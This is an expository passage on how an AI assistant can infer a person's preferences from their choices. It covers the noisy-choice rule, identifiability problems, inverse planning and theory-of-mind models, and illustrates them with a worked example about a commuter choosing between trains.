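If β were 0, Ana would choose at random and her choices would be no evidence of what she wants. At 0.5 she would pick the suitable train with probability 0.731, and at 2 with probability 0.982. As β grows without limit, her behavior approaches that of the perfect chooser in the simplest model. A negative β would describe someone who tends to pick the options that suit them least. Designers almost always exclude negative values, usually without saying so.

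Adding 5 to the value of both trains does not change the predicted choice probabilities, because only the difference between the values matters. Doubling the utilities and halving β also leaves the probabilities the same, so choices alone cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses a case where each person's β is unknown. Its procedure first recovers each person's costs multiplied by β, and needs a further estimate to separate the two.

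*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) brings together two ways of deriving the rule. Economists supposed that each option carries a hidden bonus that the person can see and the observer cannot. For example, a friend might be travelling on the slow train that morning. The person takes the option with the highest total value, including the bonus. If the bonuses follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer's probabilities have exactly the form above. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour, derived the same formula differently. Some of them treat departures from the best option as errors.

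The two readings give the same probabilities but imply different actions for an assistant. If Ana takes the "wrong" train 12 per cent of the time because she is careless, a helpful assistant might remind her which one to take. If she takes it because her friend is on it, she was right each time and a reminder would be a nuisance.

When a choice has later consequences, U becomes the total value the option leads to, including the value of what the person expects to do afterwards. This form of the rule has predicted routes well. Rawat and Rust report that one early model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' paths in data not used to fit it. A much larger model, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

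*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends the rule from choices between products to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off, as long as the designer states which options the person was choosing from. Suppose the assistant is about to buy Ana a ticket for the slow train and she presses "cancel". Buying her own ticket is a chore, so cancelling is worth 1 to her whichever train she prefers. If she wants speed, the slow ticket is worth 0 and she cancels with probability 0.731. If she wants to save money, it is worth 2 and she cancels with probability 0.269. The cancellation favours speed by 2.7 to one, which makes it weaker evidence than seeing her board the fast train.

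People may be more careful with some kinds of feedback than with others. In its simulations, *MAVRL* (2026) uses separate values of β for comparisons and demonstrations. It also models the probability that a person stops the system as depending on how much they have already lost by letting it continue.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The noisy-choice rule assumes that mistakes are independent of one another and become rarer as their consequences get worse. But many real mistakes recur for reasons unrelated to how bad their consequences are.

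Suppose Ana wants speed but has heard, wrongly, that engineers are working on the fast line all week. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the fast train will not run, and a wasted wait would be worth −1 to her. The expected utility of waiting for the fast train is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4, compared with 0 for the slow train, so she takes the slow train with probability 0.60. An assistant that ignores her beliefs expects someone who wants speed to take the slow train with probability 0.119. If she takes it five mornings running, the assistant multiplies the odds that she wants to save money by 7.4 each time and reaches about 22,000 to one. Lowering β would only make the assistant reach the wrong conclusion more slowly. The assistant needs to calculate Ana's expected utility from her beliefs instead of its own.

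Habit leads to overcounting even when the person has no false beliefs. Ana may have compared the trains once, as a student, and walked to the same platform ever since. Her next six hundred trips then provide no more evidence than that one decision, which she made when she had much less money.

Impatience makes people's preferences depend on when somebody measures them. In the standard model, hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the money today. If both dates move 30 days into the future, the values become 3.2 and 3.4, and the same person prefers to wait. Similarly, Ana might plan on Sunday to save money by taking the slow train, then buy a ticket for the fast train on Monday when she finds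 it at the platform. An assistant would record a preference for speed if it saw only Monday's purchase, or for saving money if it saw only Sunday's plan.

The rule can also fail because the designer has the wrong list of options. Suppose a coach also makes the journey, even more cheaply than the slow train. It would be worth 4 to Ana if she wants to save money and 0 if she wants speed, but she has never heard of it. She takes the slow train. An assistant that knows she was choosing between two trains finds that this favours saving money by 7.4 to one. An assistant that assumes she also considered the coach calculates as follows:

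| | If Ana wants speed | If Ana wants to save money |
|---|---|---|
| Fast train | e² = 7.4 | e⁰ = 1 |
| Slow train | e⁰ = 1 | e² = 7.4 |
| Coach | e⁰ = 1 | e⁴ = 54.6 |
| Probability of the slow train | 1 / 9.4 = 0.107 | 7.4 / 63.0 = 0.117 |

The odds are now 1.1 to one, so her choice appears to be almost no evidence. If the coach were worth 6 to a thrifty Ana, the same calculation would favour speed by about six to one, because it assumes that anyone who wanted to save money would have taken the coach. An online shop risks the same mistake whenever it assumes that a customer saw and rejected an item far down a page.

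Speech is also behaviour, and people often choose their words for effect. Ana might tell a colleague who campaigns on climate change that she loves the slow train. If she discovers that the assistant responds to strong complaints, she has a reason to exaggerate her dislike of the train. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback* addresses strategic answers with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a payment scheme from auction theory that makes honesty each participant's best strategy. Charging Ana for her opinions would be impractical for a household assistant, so its observation model has to include her reasons for speaking.

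### Inferring preferences from ignorant and inconsistent people

An agent can model why people depart from their best choice instead of treating every departure as noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

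Their method starts with a program that simulates a person making decisions. The program has five adjustable parts: the person's utilities, their beliefs about the world, the amount of noise in their choices, the strength of their impatience, and whether they discount the future hyperbolically and, if so, foresee that they will. The researchers run the program for every combination on a grid of values and record the probability of the observed behaviour under each. Bayesian updating then gives a joint probability distribution over preferences, beliefs and biases. The program still selects actions with the noisy-choice rule, but beliefs and biases can now explain some of the behaviour that would otherwise be attributed to noise.

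The test cases are short walks around a map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. This is a poor plan whatever she wants, because the other branch was closer to where she started. The model can explain her choice if she discounts hyperbolically and fails to foresee her own temptation. She prefers the cafe from a distance but prefers the donut once she is next to the store. For this to be true, the cafe must be worth more to her than a donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the store.

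Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the nearby store. If the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. The model keeps both explanations and gives the noodle shop a high utility only in the cases where Beth believed it was open.

The researchers then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had evidence that the walker liked the cafe and that the walker knew what was open. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 participants had no information about the walker's preferences or knowledge, and wrote explanations in their own words. Some suggested that the walker hadn't known about the closer donut store, which is the problem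 of the unseen option. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the participants'. In both sets, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which fits these walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

In the third experiment, fifty participants saw someone choose the donut store twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour on the cafe visit. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, whereas a model without impatience predicted that they preferred donuts. Of the participants, 54 per cent said the person preferred the cafe, with a reported margin of 7 points either way. That range includes an even split, and fifty yes-or-no answers would normally have a margin about twice as wide. The result is consistent with people discounting the more frequent choice, but it is weak evidence that most of them do.

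The experiments could not show that the model finds true preferences, because the walkers were fictional and the model's answers were compared with other people's intuitions. Evans and colleagues name a better standard as a priority for later work. Their joint model is still the right form for an assistant's beliefs about Ana. Her five trips on the slow train would raise both the probability that she wants to save money and the probability that she has heard a false rumour. The assistant could find out which is true by mentioning that the fast line is open.

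### Why more behaviour does not settle the question

Researchers call preferences identifiable if unlimited behavioural data could determine them. Preferences can be unidentifiable even when the person never makes a mistake. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. This works for the trains, because the logarithms of 0.881 and 0.119 are −0.13 and −2.13, which gives the correct difference of 2. But when actions have later consequences, the trivial reward mixes what Ana enjoys now with what she expects to gain later.

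More generally, an observer can add a bonus for reaching a situation and subtract it when the person leaves. Suppose the assistant credits Ana with 5 points for setting out for the station and deducts 5 when she leaves the station. Ignoring discounting, every completed journey has the same total as before, so the assistant predicts the same behaviour. Then a flood closes the road, and setting out only brings her back home. Under the altered reward, the assistant would now predict that Ana will set out repeatedly to collect her 5 points, because she never reaches the station, where they would be deducted when she left.

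Better data can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards are identifiable, up to a constant, if researchers observe the person in two environments that work differently enough. Alternatively, they can fix the value of one action in each situation, for example by assuming that a reader who abandons a serial novel gets exactly zero from then on. If that assumption is false, the model will still fit past choices perfectly but may predict future ones badly. These methods generally also require the person to have accurate beliefs and to follow the model's decision rule.

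Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the last requirement. They suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observer must recover both from the behaviour they produce together.

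Any reward function at all will fit. For whatever reward the observer proposes, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The trains show how different the candidates can be:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | Probability of the fast train |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (fast 2, slow 0) | Noisily, with β = 1 | 0.881 |
| Speed, twice as much (fast 4, slow 0) | More noisily, with β = 0.5 | 0.881 |
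| To save money (fast 0, slow 2) | Perversely, with β = −1 | 0.881 |
| Neither | A habit takes her to the fast train on 88.1 per cent of days | 0.881 |

The second row differs from the first only in scale, which is harmless while the assistant acts for Ana alone. The third row reverses her preferences, and the assistant can't rule it out by continuing to observe her on trains.

The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and they argue that this favours the wrong candidates. A correct pair of planner and reward always reproduces the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

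- The person wants nothing, and the planner is a list of what they do.
- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and 0 for anything else.
- The person loses 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always chooses the worst option.

Each explanation needs only a few lines in addition to the behaviour. Reversing a sensible explanation adds only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

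The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it includes information that the behaviour does not, namely which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one familiar bias, an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, and the explanation would have to include why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this qualitative part of the argument as a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. They also considered measures that count running time as well as length, but these did not remove the problem.

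All these explanations make the same predictions, so the argument doesn't affect a system that only predicts which train Ana will take. It matters when a system tries to help her, because the right action depends on which explanation is true. If she is perfectly rational by definition, she never needs help, but if she always chooses the worst option, the system should do the opposite of whatever she does.

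### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. People manage to infer each other's wants and often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it removes the perverse Ana from the table. Another might be that a person who repeatedly regrets an action when calm was probably making a mistake.

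Choosing these assumptions is partly a decision about whose judgement counts. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that even the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. In Ana's case, somebody has to decide whether her Sunday plan or her Monday purchase better reflects what she wants. A probability distribution can represent uncertainty about that, but somebody still has to choose its starting values.

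An observer can also learn about one unknown by making an assumption about another. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed, reasonably, that each server wanted to win the game, then used the direction of their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. An assistant could similarly look for situations in which almost everybody wants the same thing, such as catching a train they have paid for, and use them to learn how a person plans and what they tend to get wrong. This helps in other situations only if the person makes similar mistakes there.

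Combining several kinds of evidence helps when they go wrong for different reasons. The false rumour affects which train Ana takes but not whether she says she is in a hurry, while her wish to impress a colleague affects what she says but not what she buys when alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, however, because speech and corrections are behaviour too, and a sufficiently perverse Ana would also say the opposite of what she wanted. The extra evidence becomes useful once the designer assumes, for example, that most of what she says in private is sincere.

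Examining how someone makes a decision could provide evidence about their motives that their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The engineer would still need to know what the program's variables meant, and nobody can yet reliably interpret a human brain in this way.

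A system might also learn people's biases from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes two earlier results. Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues, however, found that an irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one if the type of irrationality is known.

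Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model to supply the knowledge of biases. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. They took questions designed to trigger biases, such as the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Another model estimated how likely each judgement was to be biased, and the training gave suspect judgements a β close to 0 and the others a β closer to 1.

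On the larger of two test sets, the resulting model answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before any training. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the figure fell to about 1.7 per cent. No fixed value helped because, if 75 per cent of judgements favour the biased answer, the noisy-choice rule fits them best when β times the difference in reward is 1.1 in that answer's favour. A smaller β only makes the inferred difference larger. With separate values of β, one sound judgement at 0.9 can outweigh three biased judgements at 0.1, which have a combined weight of 0.3.

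The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than after training with a fixed β, but it was at most one point higher for the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55 per cent. The researchers also used a small set of labelled examples to correct the judge and tune the method, so the normative assumption now lies in the judge and those labels. This is acceptable for questions with a right answer, but there would be no correct answers against which to check a judge of Ana's taste in trains. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say risks paternalism.

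Some mistakes disappear as a person gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches somebody still finding out what they like, such as a new subscriber to a film service. The paper first assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing that the person's latest choice is their favourite. But no method can guarantee recovering the full reward. If Ana settles on the fast train and never takes the other again, the observer cannot tell whether she prefers it by 2 or by 0.2.

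An observer can learn more if the person settles into noisy choice with a known β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then estimate all the rewards from how often the person makes each choice, provided the rewards have a known total. If Ana ends up on the fast train 88.1 per cent of the time, a β of 1 implies a reward difference of 2. The observer infers the strength of her preference from how often she slips, so the estimate is only as accurate as the assumption about why she slips.

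### How much a wrong model costs

No observation model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. Hong and colleagues prove that it can cause a large one. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior is within that margin of the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. The result applies when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial.

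In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether high or low numbers are more rewarding. The observer sees the person choose 1 and concludes that they like high numbers. In fact, the person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range around 1. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions, but the only observed choice falls inside it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur at exactly the points the observer happens to see.

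They also prove a reassuring result. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the divergence between the model and the person. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as the model gives less probability to what the person really does. Two mistaken assistants show the pattern, both assuming β = 1 and accurate beliefs for an Ana who prefers the fast train by 2:

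| What the assistant has wrong | How often Ana takes the fast train | Divergence from the model | Inferred preference for the fast train | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her β is really 0.5 | 73% | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| She believes the false rumour | 40% | 0.65 | −0.4 | 5.8 |

The first assistant underestimates how much she cares but still buys the right ticket. The second assistant buys the wrong ticket. Its model is about eight times as far from her behaviour as the first assistant's, and its squared error is about six times as large.

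One condition is that a single reward fits the observations best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The other, strong log-concavity, roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it does not become attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that this natural-sounding condition fails on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when the reward is low or high but not in between.

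A linear bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a person who misjudges how the world responds to their actions, the paper bounds the divergence by the size of the misjudgement times a multiplier. That multiplier is 75,000 in the paper's grid experiments, which have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. The bound guarantees that improving the model will eventually help, but it gives little indication of how good the model has to be.

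Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the multiplier. When they simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning, small errors in the model produced small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads that were off to one side. An observer that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and the error shrank as the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones. This is a stronger test than comparing the model with people's intuitions because the true target was known, but it covered only one game with one number to infer.

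An assistant has no such target to check against. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the method still returns a well-defined reward when people do not choose as the model assumes, but it may not be the reward those people actually have. Both mistaken assistants in the table could match Ana's record of journeys exactly, one with a preference of 1.0 and the other with −0.4. The second would discover its mistake only from a different kind of evidence, such as Ana asking when the engineers will finish.

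## Updating the model after each observation

Once an assistant has an observation model, it can revise its beliefs about Ana each time she acts. The filtering rule used to track the corner shop also works for preferences, but Ana's choices depend on what she knows as well as what she wants, and what she wants can change between trips. The train example includes both complications and is small enough to work out by hand.

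### Two trips on the fast train

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ana values speed and 0.5 that she would rather save money. She takes the fast train. She would do this with probability 0.881 if she values speed and 0.119 if she would rather save money, so the posterior probability that she values speed is 0.5 × 0.881 / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881.

That calculation assumes she knew about both trains. Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that she never saw the slow, cheap train on the departures board, in which case she takes the fast one whatever she prefers. We assume that her preferences don't affect whether she saw it. The assistant now has four possibilities to consider:

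| What Ana wants | Saw the slow train? | Prior | Probability of taking the fast train | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes | 0.35 | 0.881 | 0.308 | 0.474 |
| Speed | No | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.231 |
| To save money | Yes | 0.35 | 0.119 | 0.042 | 0.064 |
| To save money | No | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.231 |

The products add up to 0.65, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The two rows in which Ana wants speed now total 0.705, well below 0.881. The two rows in which she never saw the slow train total 0.46, up from 0.3. Her trip is therefore weaker evidence about her preferences than it first appeared, and it is also evidence that she never saw the slow train.

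The assistant's estimate of Ana's preferences should now depend on what she knew. If she mentions that she compared both trains, the probability that she values speed rises to 0.881. If she says she had no idea there was a slow train, it falls back to 0.5, because she would have made the same trip either way. An assistant that had stored only the two totals, 0.705 and 0.46, could not make either correction, because the totals don't show which combinations of beliefs and preferences are probable. The assistant therefore has to infer and store her beliefs and preferences together.

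Ana may get a pay rise or a large bill before her next trip, and either could change her preference. Suppose it switches with probability 0.1, in either direction. The probability that she values speed then becomes 0.9 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.295 = 0.664. This is the transition term of the filtering rule, which earlier allowed for the shop closing.

This time the assistant shows her both trains before she books, and she takes the fast one again. The posterior probability that she values speed is 0.664 × 0.881 / (0.664 × 0.881 + 0.336 × 0.119) = 0.936. The first trip multiplied the odds by 2.4, and the second multiplied them by 7.4, about three times as much, because the assistant made sure she had seen both options.

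### Letting old evidence fade

The switching probability also makes old evidence count for less over time. If the assistant doesn't observe Ana's next ten trips, its belief that she values speed falls from 0.936 to 0.55, because she has had ten chances to change her mind.

A switching probability also lets the assistant respond when preferences change. Suppose Ana knows about both trains and takes the fast one ten times in a row. If the assistant assumes her preferences never change, she has to take the slow train ten times before the assistant returns to even odds. With a switching probability of 0.1, one slow trip lowers the probability that she values speed to 0.51, and a second lowers it to 0.12. The disadvantage is that if her preferences are stable, one careless booking will undo most of what the assistant has learned.

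People seem to make a similar allowance when they watch others. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people 99 short animations of a circle moving through a maze towards one of three lettered goals. They told participants the circle was an alien. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shorter way to goal B. If the alien walked round the wall instead, people thought it was probably not going to B. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds. A model in which the alien had one fixed goal still gave A the higher probability because of the earlier steps. A model in which the goal could change after any step switched to B, as the participants did. Across all the animations, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared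 with 0.82 for the fixed-goal model.

A much simpler rule, based only on the alien's latest move, reached 0.96, so the overall figures provide little evidence that people remember the whole path. Better evidence comes from moves that fitted A and B equally well. The simple rule gave the two goals about equal ratings, but people rated A nearly twice as likely if the alien had earlier ignored the gap.

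A switching probability of 0.25 per step best fitted these ratings. When Baker and colleagues showed other participants the longer paths and asked what the alien had wanted at an earlier point, the best fit was 0.65. The right rate of forgetting is therefore hard to infer from human judgement, even in a maze. An assistant modelling Ana needs several rates, because she may be in a hurry for an hour but careful with money for decades.

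### Running a planner backwards

The maze models use inverse planning, which works like Evans and colleagues' method for the walks past the donut store. The observer runs a planning program with different goals and checks how probable each goal makes the observed behaviour. The models assume that the alien knows the whole maze, so they cannot represent a mistaken belief.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed that assumption. In the paper's example, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.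 Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be in the far spot, although that truck never appears.

The model starts with a grid of the student's possible desires and initial beliefs. For each combination, it calculates what he can see from each position, how that should change his beliefs, and which step he would probably take next. Each step carries a small penalty, so a detour is evidence that he hoped to find something better.

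The researchers compared the model with 16 people's judgements of 73 scenarios. They had created 78 but left out five in which the student's behaviour made no rational sense.

| Model | Correlation with judgements of desires | Correlation with judgements of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
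| Rule based only on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that assumes the student knows everything can't explain his false beliefs. It is also worse at judging his desires, for the same reason that the assistant was overconfident when it assumed Ana had seen both trains. The movement rule did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fit ten weights to people's answers. It did worst on desires.

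In a second experiment, participants worked out where three hidden food carts were by watching someone who could see them. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule. An assistant can use the same reasoning to update its world model. If Ana walks to the corner shop and comes straight back without bread, the shop is probably closed.

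Like Evans and colleagues' experiments, both of these measure agreement with other people's intuitions. People also act from habit, as Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), and someone can follow a habitual path without a plan.

Inverse planning also takes much more computation as the number of possibilities grows. Ana's first trip had four combinations of wants and knowledge. With twenty yes-or-no facts about her, there would be more than a million, and the program would have to work out a plan for each one. Practical systems therefore consider only a few possibilities, or train a network to estimate the answer directly.

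### Letting a language model propose the possibilities

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which facts about a person to include. The system answers questions about the characters in a story. The language model first extracts what happened and proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might answer the question, such as a character's belief or goal. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and discards the implausible ones. It then estimates each probability the calculation needs, such as how likely a character with a particular belief and goal is to take a particular action. The system combines these estimates into an answer using ordinary probability rules.

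In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them, and Kavya starts arranging them into a bouquet. The system has to estimate the probability that she believes they are still fresh. Its initial model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. This model gives a probability of 0.5, because the story doesn't say whether she noticed the damage. The system then adds her goal and her action. She wants a beautiful bouquet, so she would be unlikely to use the roses if she knew they were damaged.

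AutoToM decides whether to add a variable by calculating a score:

score = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The constant α sets the penalty for complexity. The system adds whichever variable raises the score most. If the score is still too low, it includes an earlier moment from the story and tries again.

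Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9 per cent correctly, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o, the language model it uses, on its own. When the researchers specified the variables by hand, accuracy was 82.7 per cent, less than two points higher than with automatic selection. Always including the whole story took more computation and reduced accuracy, because the irrelevant events interfered with the system's inferences. Zhang and colleagues report that the system sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or overlooks a variable it needs.

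Another weakness of AutoToM's scoring rule is that it rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. On Ana's first trip, the model that ignored what she had seen gave a probability of 0.881, with an entropy of 0.36. Adding her knowledge of the trains lowered the probability to 0.705 and raised the entropy to 0.61. The rule would therefore reject the extra variable, although the less confident answer is correct.

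A system can instead add a variable when its predictions fail. *Oh, Now I See What You Want* (Lymperopoulos and Scheutz, 2024) describes a customer who buys a cheese strudel on some mornings and baklava on others, although the bakery looks the same every day. The program in the paper counts what a person does in each kind of situation. If it has enough observations of a situation and the person then does something very improbable given the counts, it adds a hidden state to separate the two cases. The state has no name, but it can help predict what the customer does next, such as sitting down for coffee after buying strudel or leaving after buying baklava. The researchers tested the method only in simple simulated worlds.

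Later work has exceeded AutoToM's accuracy with a less probabilistic approach. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) argue that a language model often fails because it has read the whole story and answers using all of it, rather than only what the character knows. Their system keeps separate records of the true state of the world, what each character could observe and what each character therefore believes. Fixed rules update the beliefs. For example, a message changes only its recipients' beliefs.

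UserHarness averaged 95.9 per cent on the same five sets of questions with its best language model, 13.5 points above AutoToM. Every language model Qian and colleagues tried with it scored above 92 per cent, including small ones that scored around 50 per cent without it. This is good evidence for keeping a person's beliefs separate from the facts. But each test question has one correct answer, which often follows from who saw what. An assistant can't deduce Ana's taste in trains from what she has seen, so it still needs probabilities for her preferences.

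### Writing programs about minds

Models of nested beliefs are hard to build because their structure changes with the situation. A model of Ana choosing a train has one person in it, but if she is choosing a film for Ben, the model also has to include Ben and what she thinks he wants. A standard probabilistic model has a fixed number of variables and connections, so a designer has to build a new one for each case.

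*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) discusses a programming language called memo that makes this easier. Its basic commands include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses", and programmers can nest them to describe, for example, what Ana thinks Ben wants. The language turns each program into a probabilistic model and runs the calculations on graphics processors, which can do many at once. Several laboratories use it to study how people reason about each other.

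Chandra and colleagues compare the memo language to a scientific theory and each program to a model built with that theory. Just as the same laws of electromagnetism apply to every circuit diagram, the same general assumptions about how minds work apply to every memo program. The programmer has to supply everything else, which for a program about trains includes the timetable, the fares and the list of things Ana might want. Researchers can also change the language itself. For example, they can remove its ability to represent false beliefs, which gives a possible model of how a three-year-old reasons.

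With memo, an assistant could write down a nested model more easily and would be less likely to make arithmetic mistakes. Memo would not help it choose the right possibilities, which AutoToM leaves to a language model. Faster processors only postpone the problem of size, because the number of cases still multiplies with each level of nesting.

### Training a network on behaviour

A neural network can learn to predict what people will do from records of their past behaviour, without anybody writing a planner. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018). Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network, ToMnet, on the behaviour of many artificial agents. It condensed an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers and used the list to predict what the agent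 would do next, even for agents that were not in its training data. But as with other learned vectors, nobody can find the part of the list that represents a belief and change it.

Doering and colleagues designed a network with separate outputs for beliefs and desires. They simulated pedestrians walking between 24 places, such as cafes and classrooms. Every place was open, but some pedestrians wrongly believed that certain places were closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten past walks. It estimates their beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones, since somebody who has stopped going to a favourite cafe may think it has closed. It can use only these two estimates and the current walk so far to predict the destination.

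An engineer can therefore change one estimate and see how the predictions change. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's preferences with those of someone looking for food, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that serve food. Marking the likely destination as closed reduced its predicted probability, though the effects were less clear-cut.

Halfway through a walk, the network predicted the right destination 36 per cent of the time, and an inverse-planning program with an accurate model of how the simulated pedestrians moved did so 35 per cent of the time. By the end of the walk, the program was right 93 per cent of the time and the network 56 per cent, partly because the network averages over the whole path and gives little weight to where the pedestrian stopped.

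The network was much worse at estimating what people believed. It scored 33 per cent at detecting false beliefs on F1, a measure that combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its detections that were correct. Removing the belief estimates changed the accuracy of its predicted destinations by less than one percentage point, so they contributed almost nothing to ordinary prediction. They are still useful for asking questions such as "what if she thought it was closed?"

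This method is difficult to apply to real people because Doering and colleagues trained the network on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which only a simulation can provide. The simulation also kept each pedestrian's preferences fixed, so a sudden change in behaviour could only be due to a changed belief or chance. Real people's preferences can change too. If Ana stops going to a cafe, she may think it has closed, or she may no longer like the coffee.

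### HyperTrace, step by step

Many of the preferences a chat assistant encounters are hard to list in advance, such as how much detail somebody likes in an explanation. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that represents these preferences as five sentences, each with a weight. The system learns from the user's choice among several replies. The underlying method, sequential Monte Carlo, approximates a full probability distribution with a small set of weighted guesses.

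The system first asks a language model five times whether the exchange contains evidence about the user's preferences, and learns from the choice only if most of the answers are yes. This step removed 49 per cent of exchanges in one dataset, often because they were greetings or because one reply was simply better than the rest.

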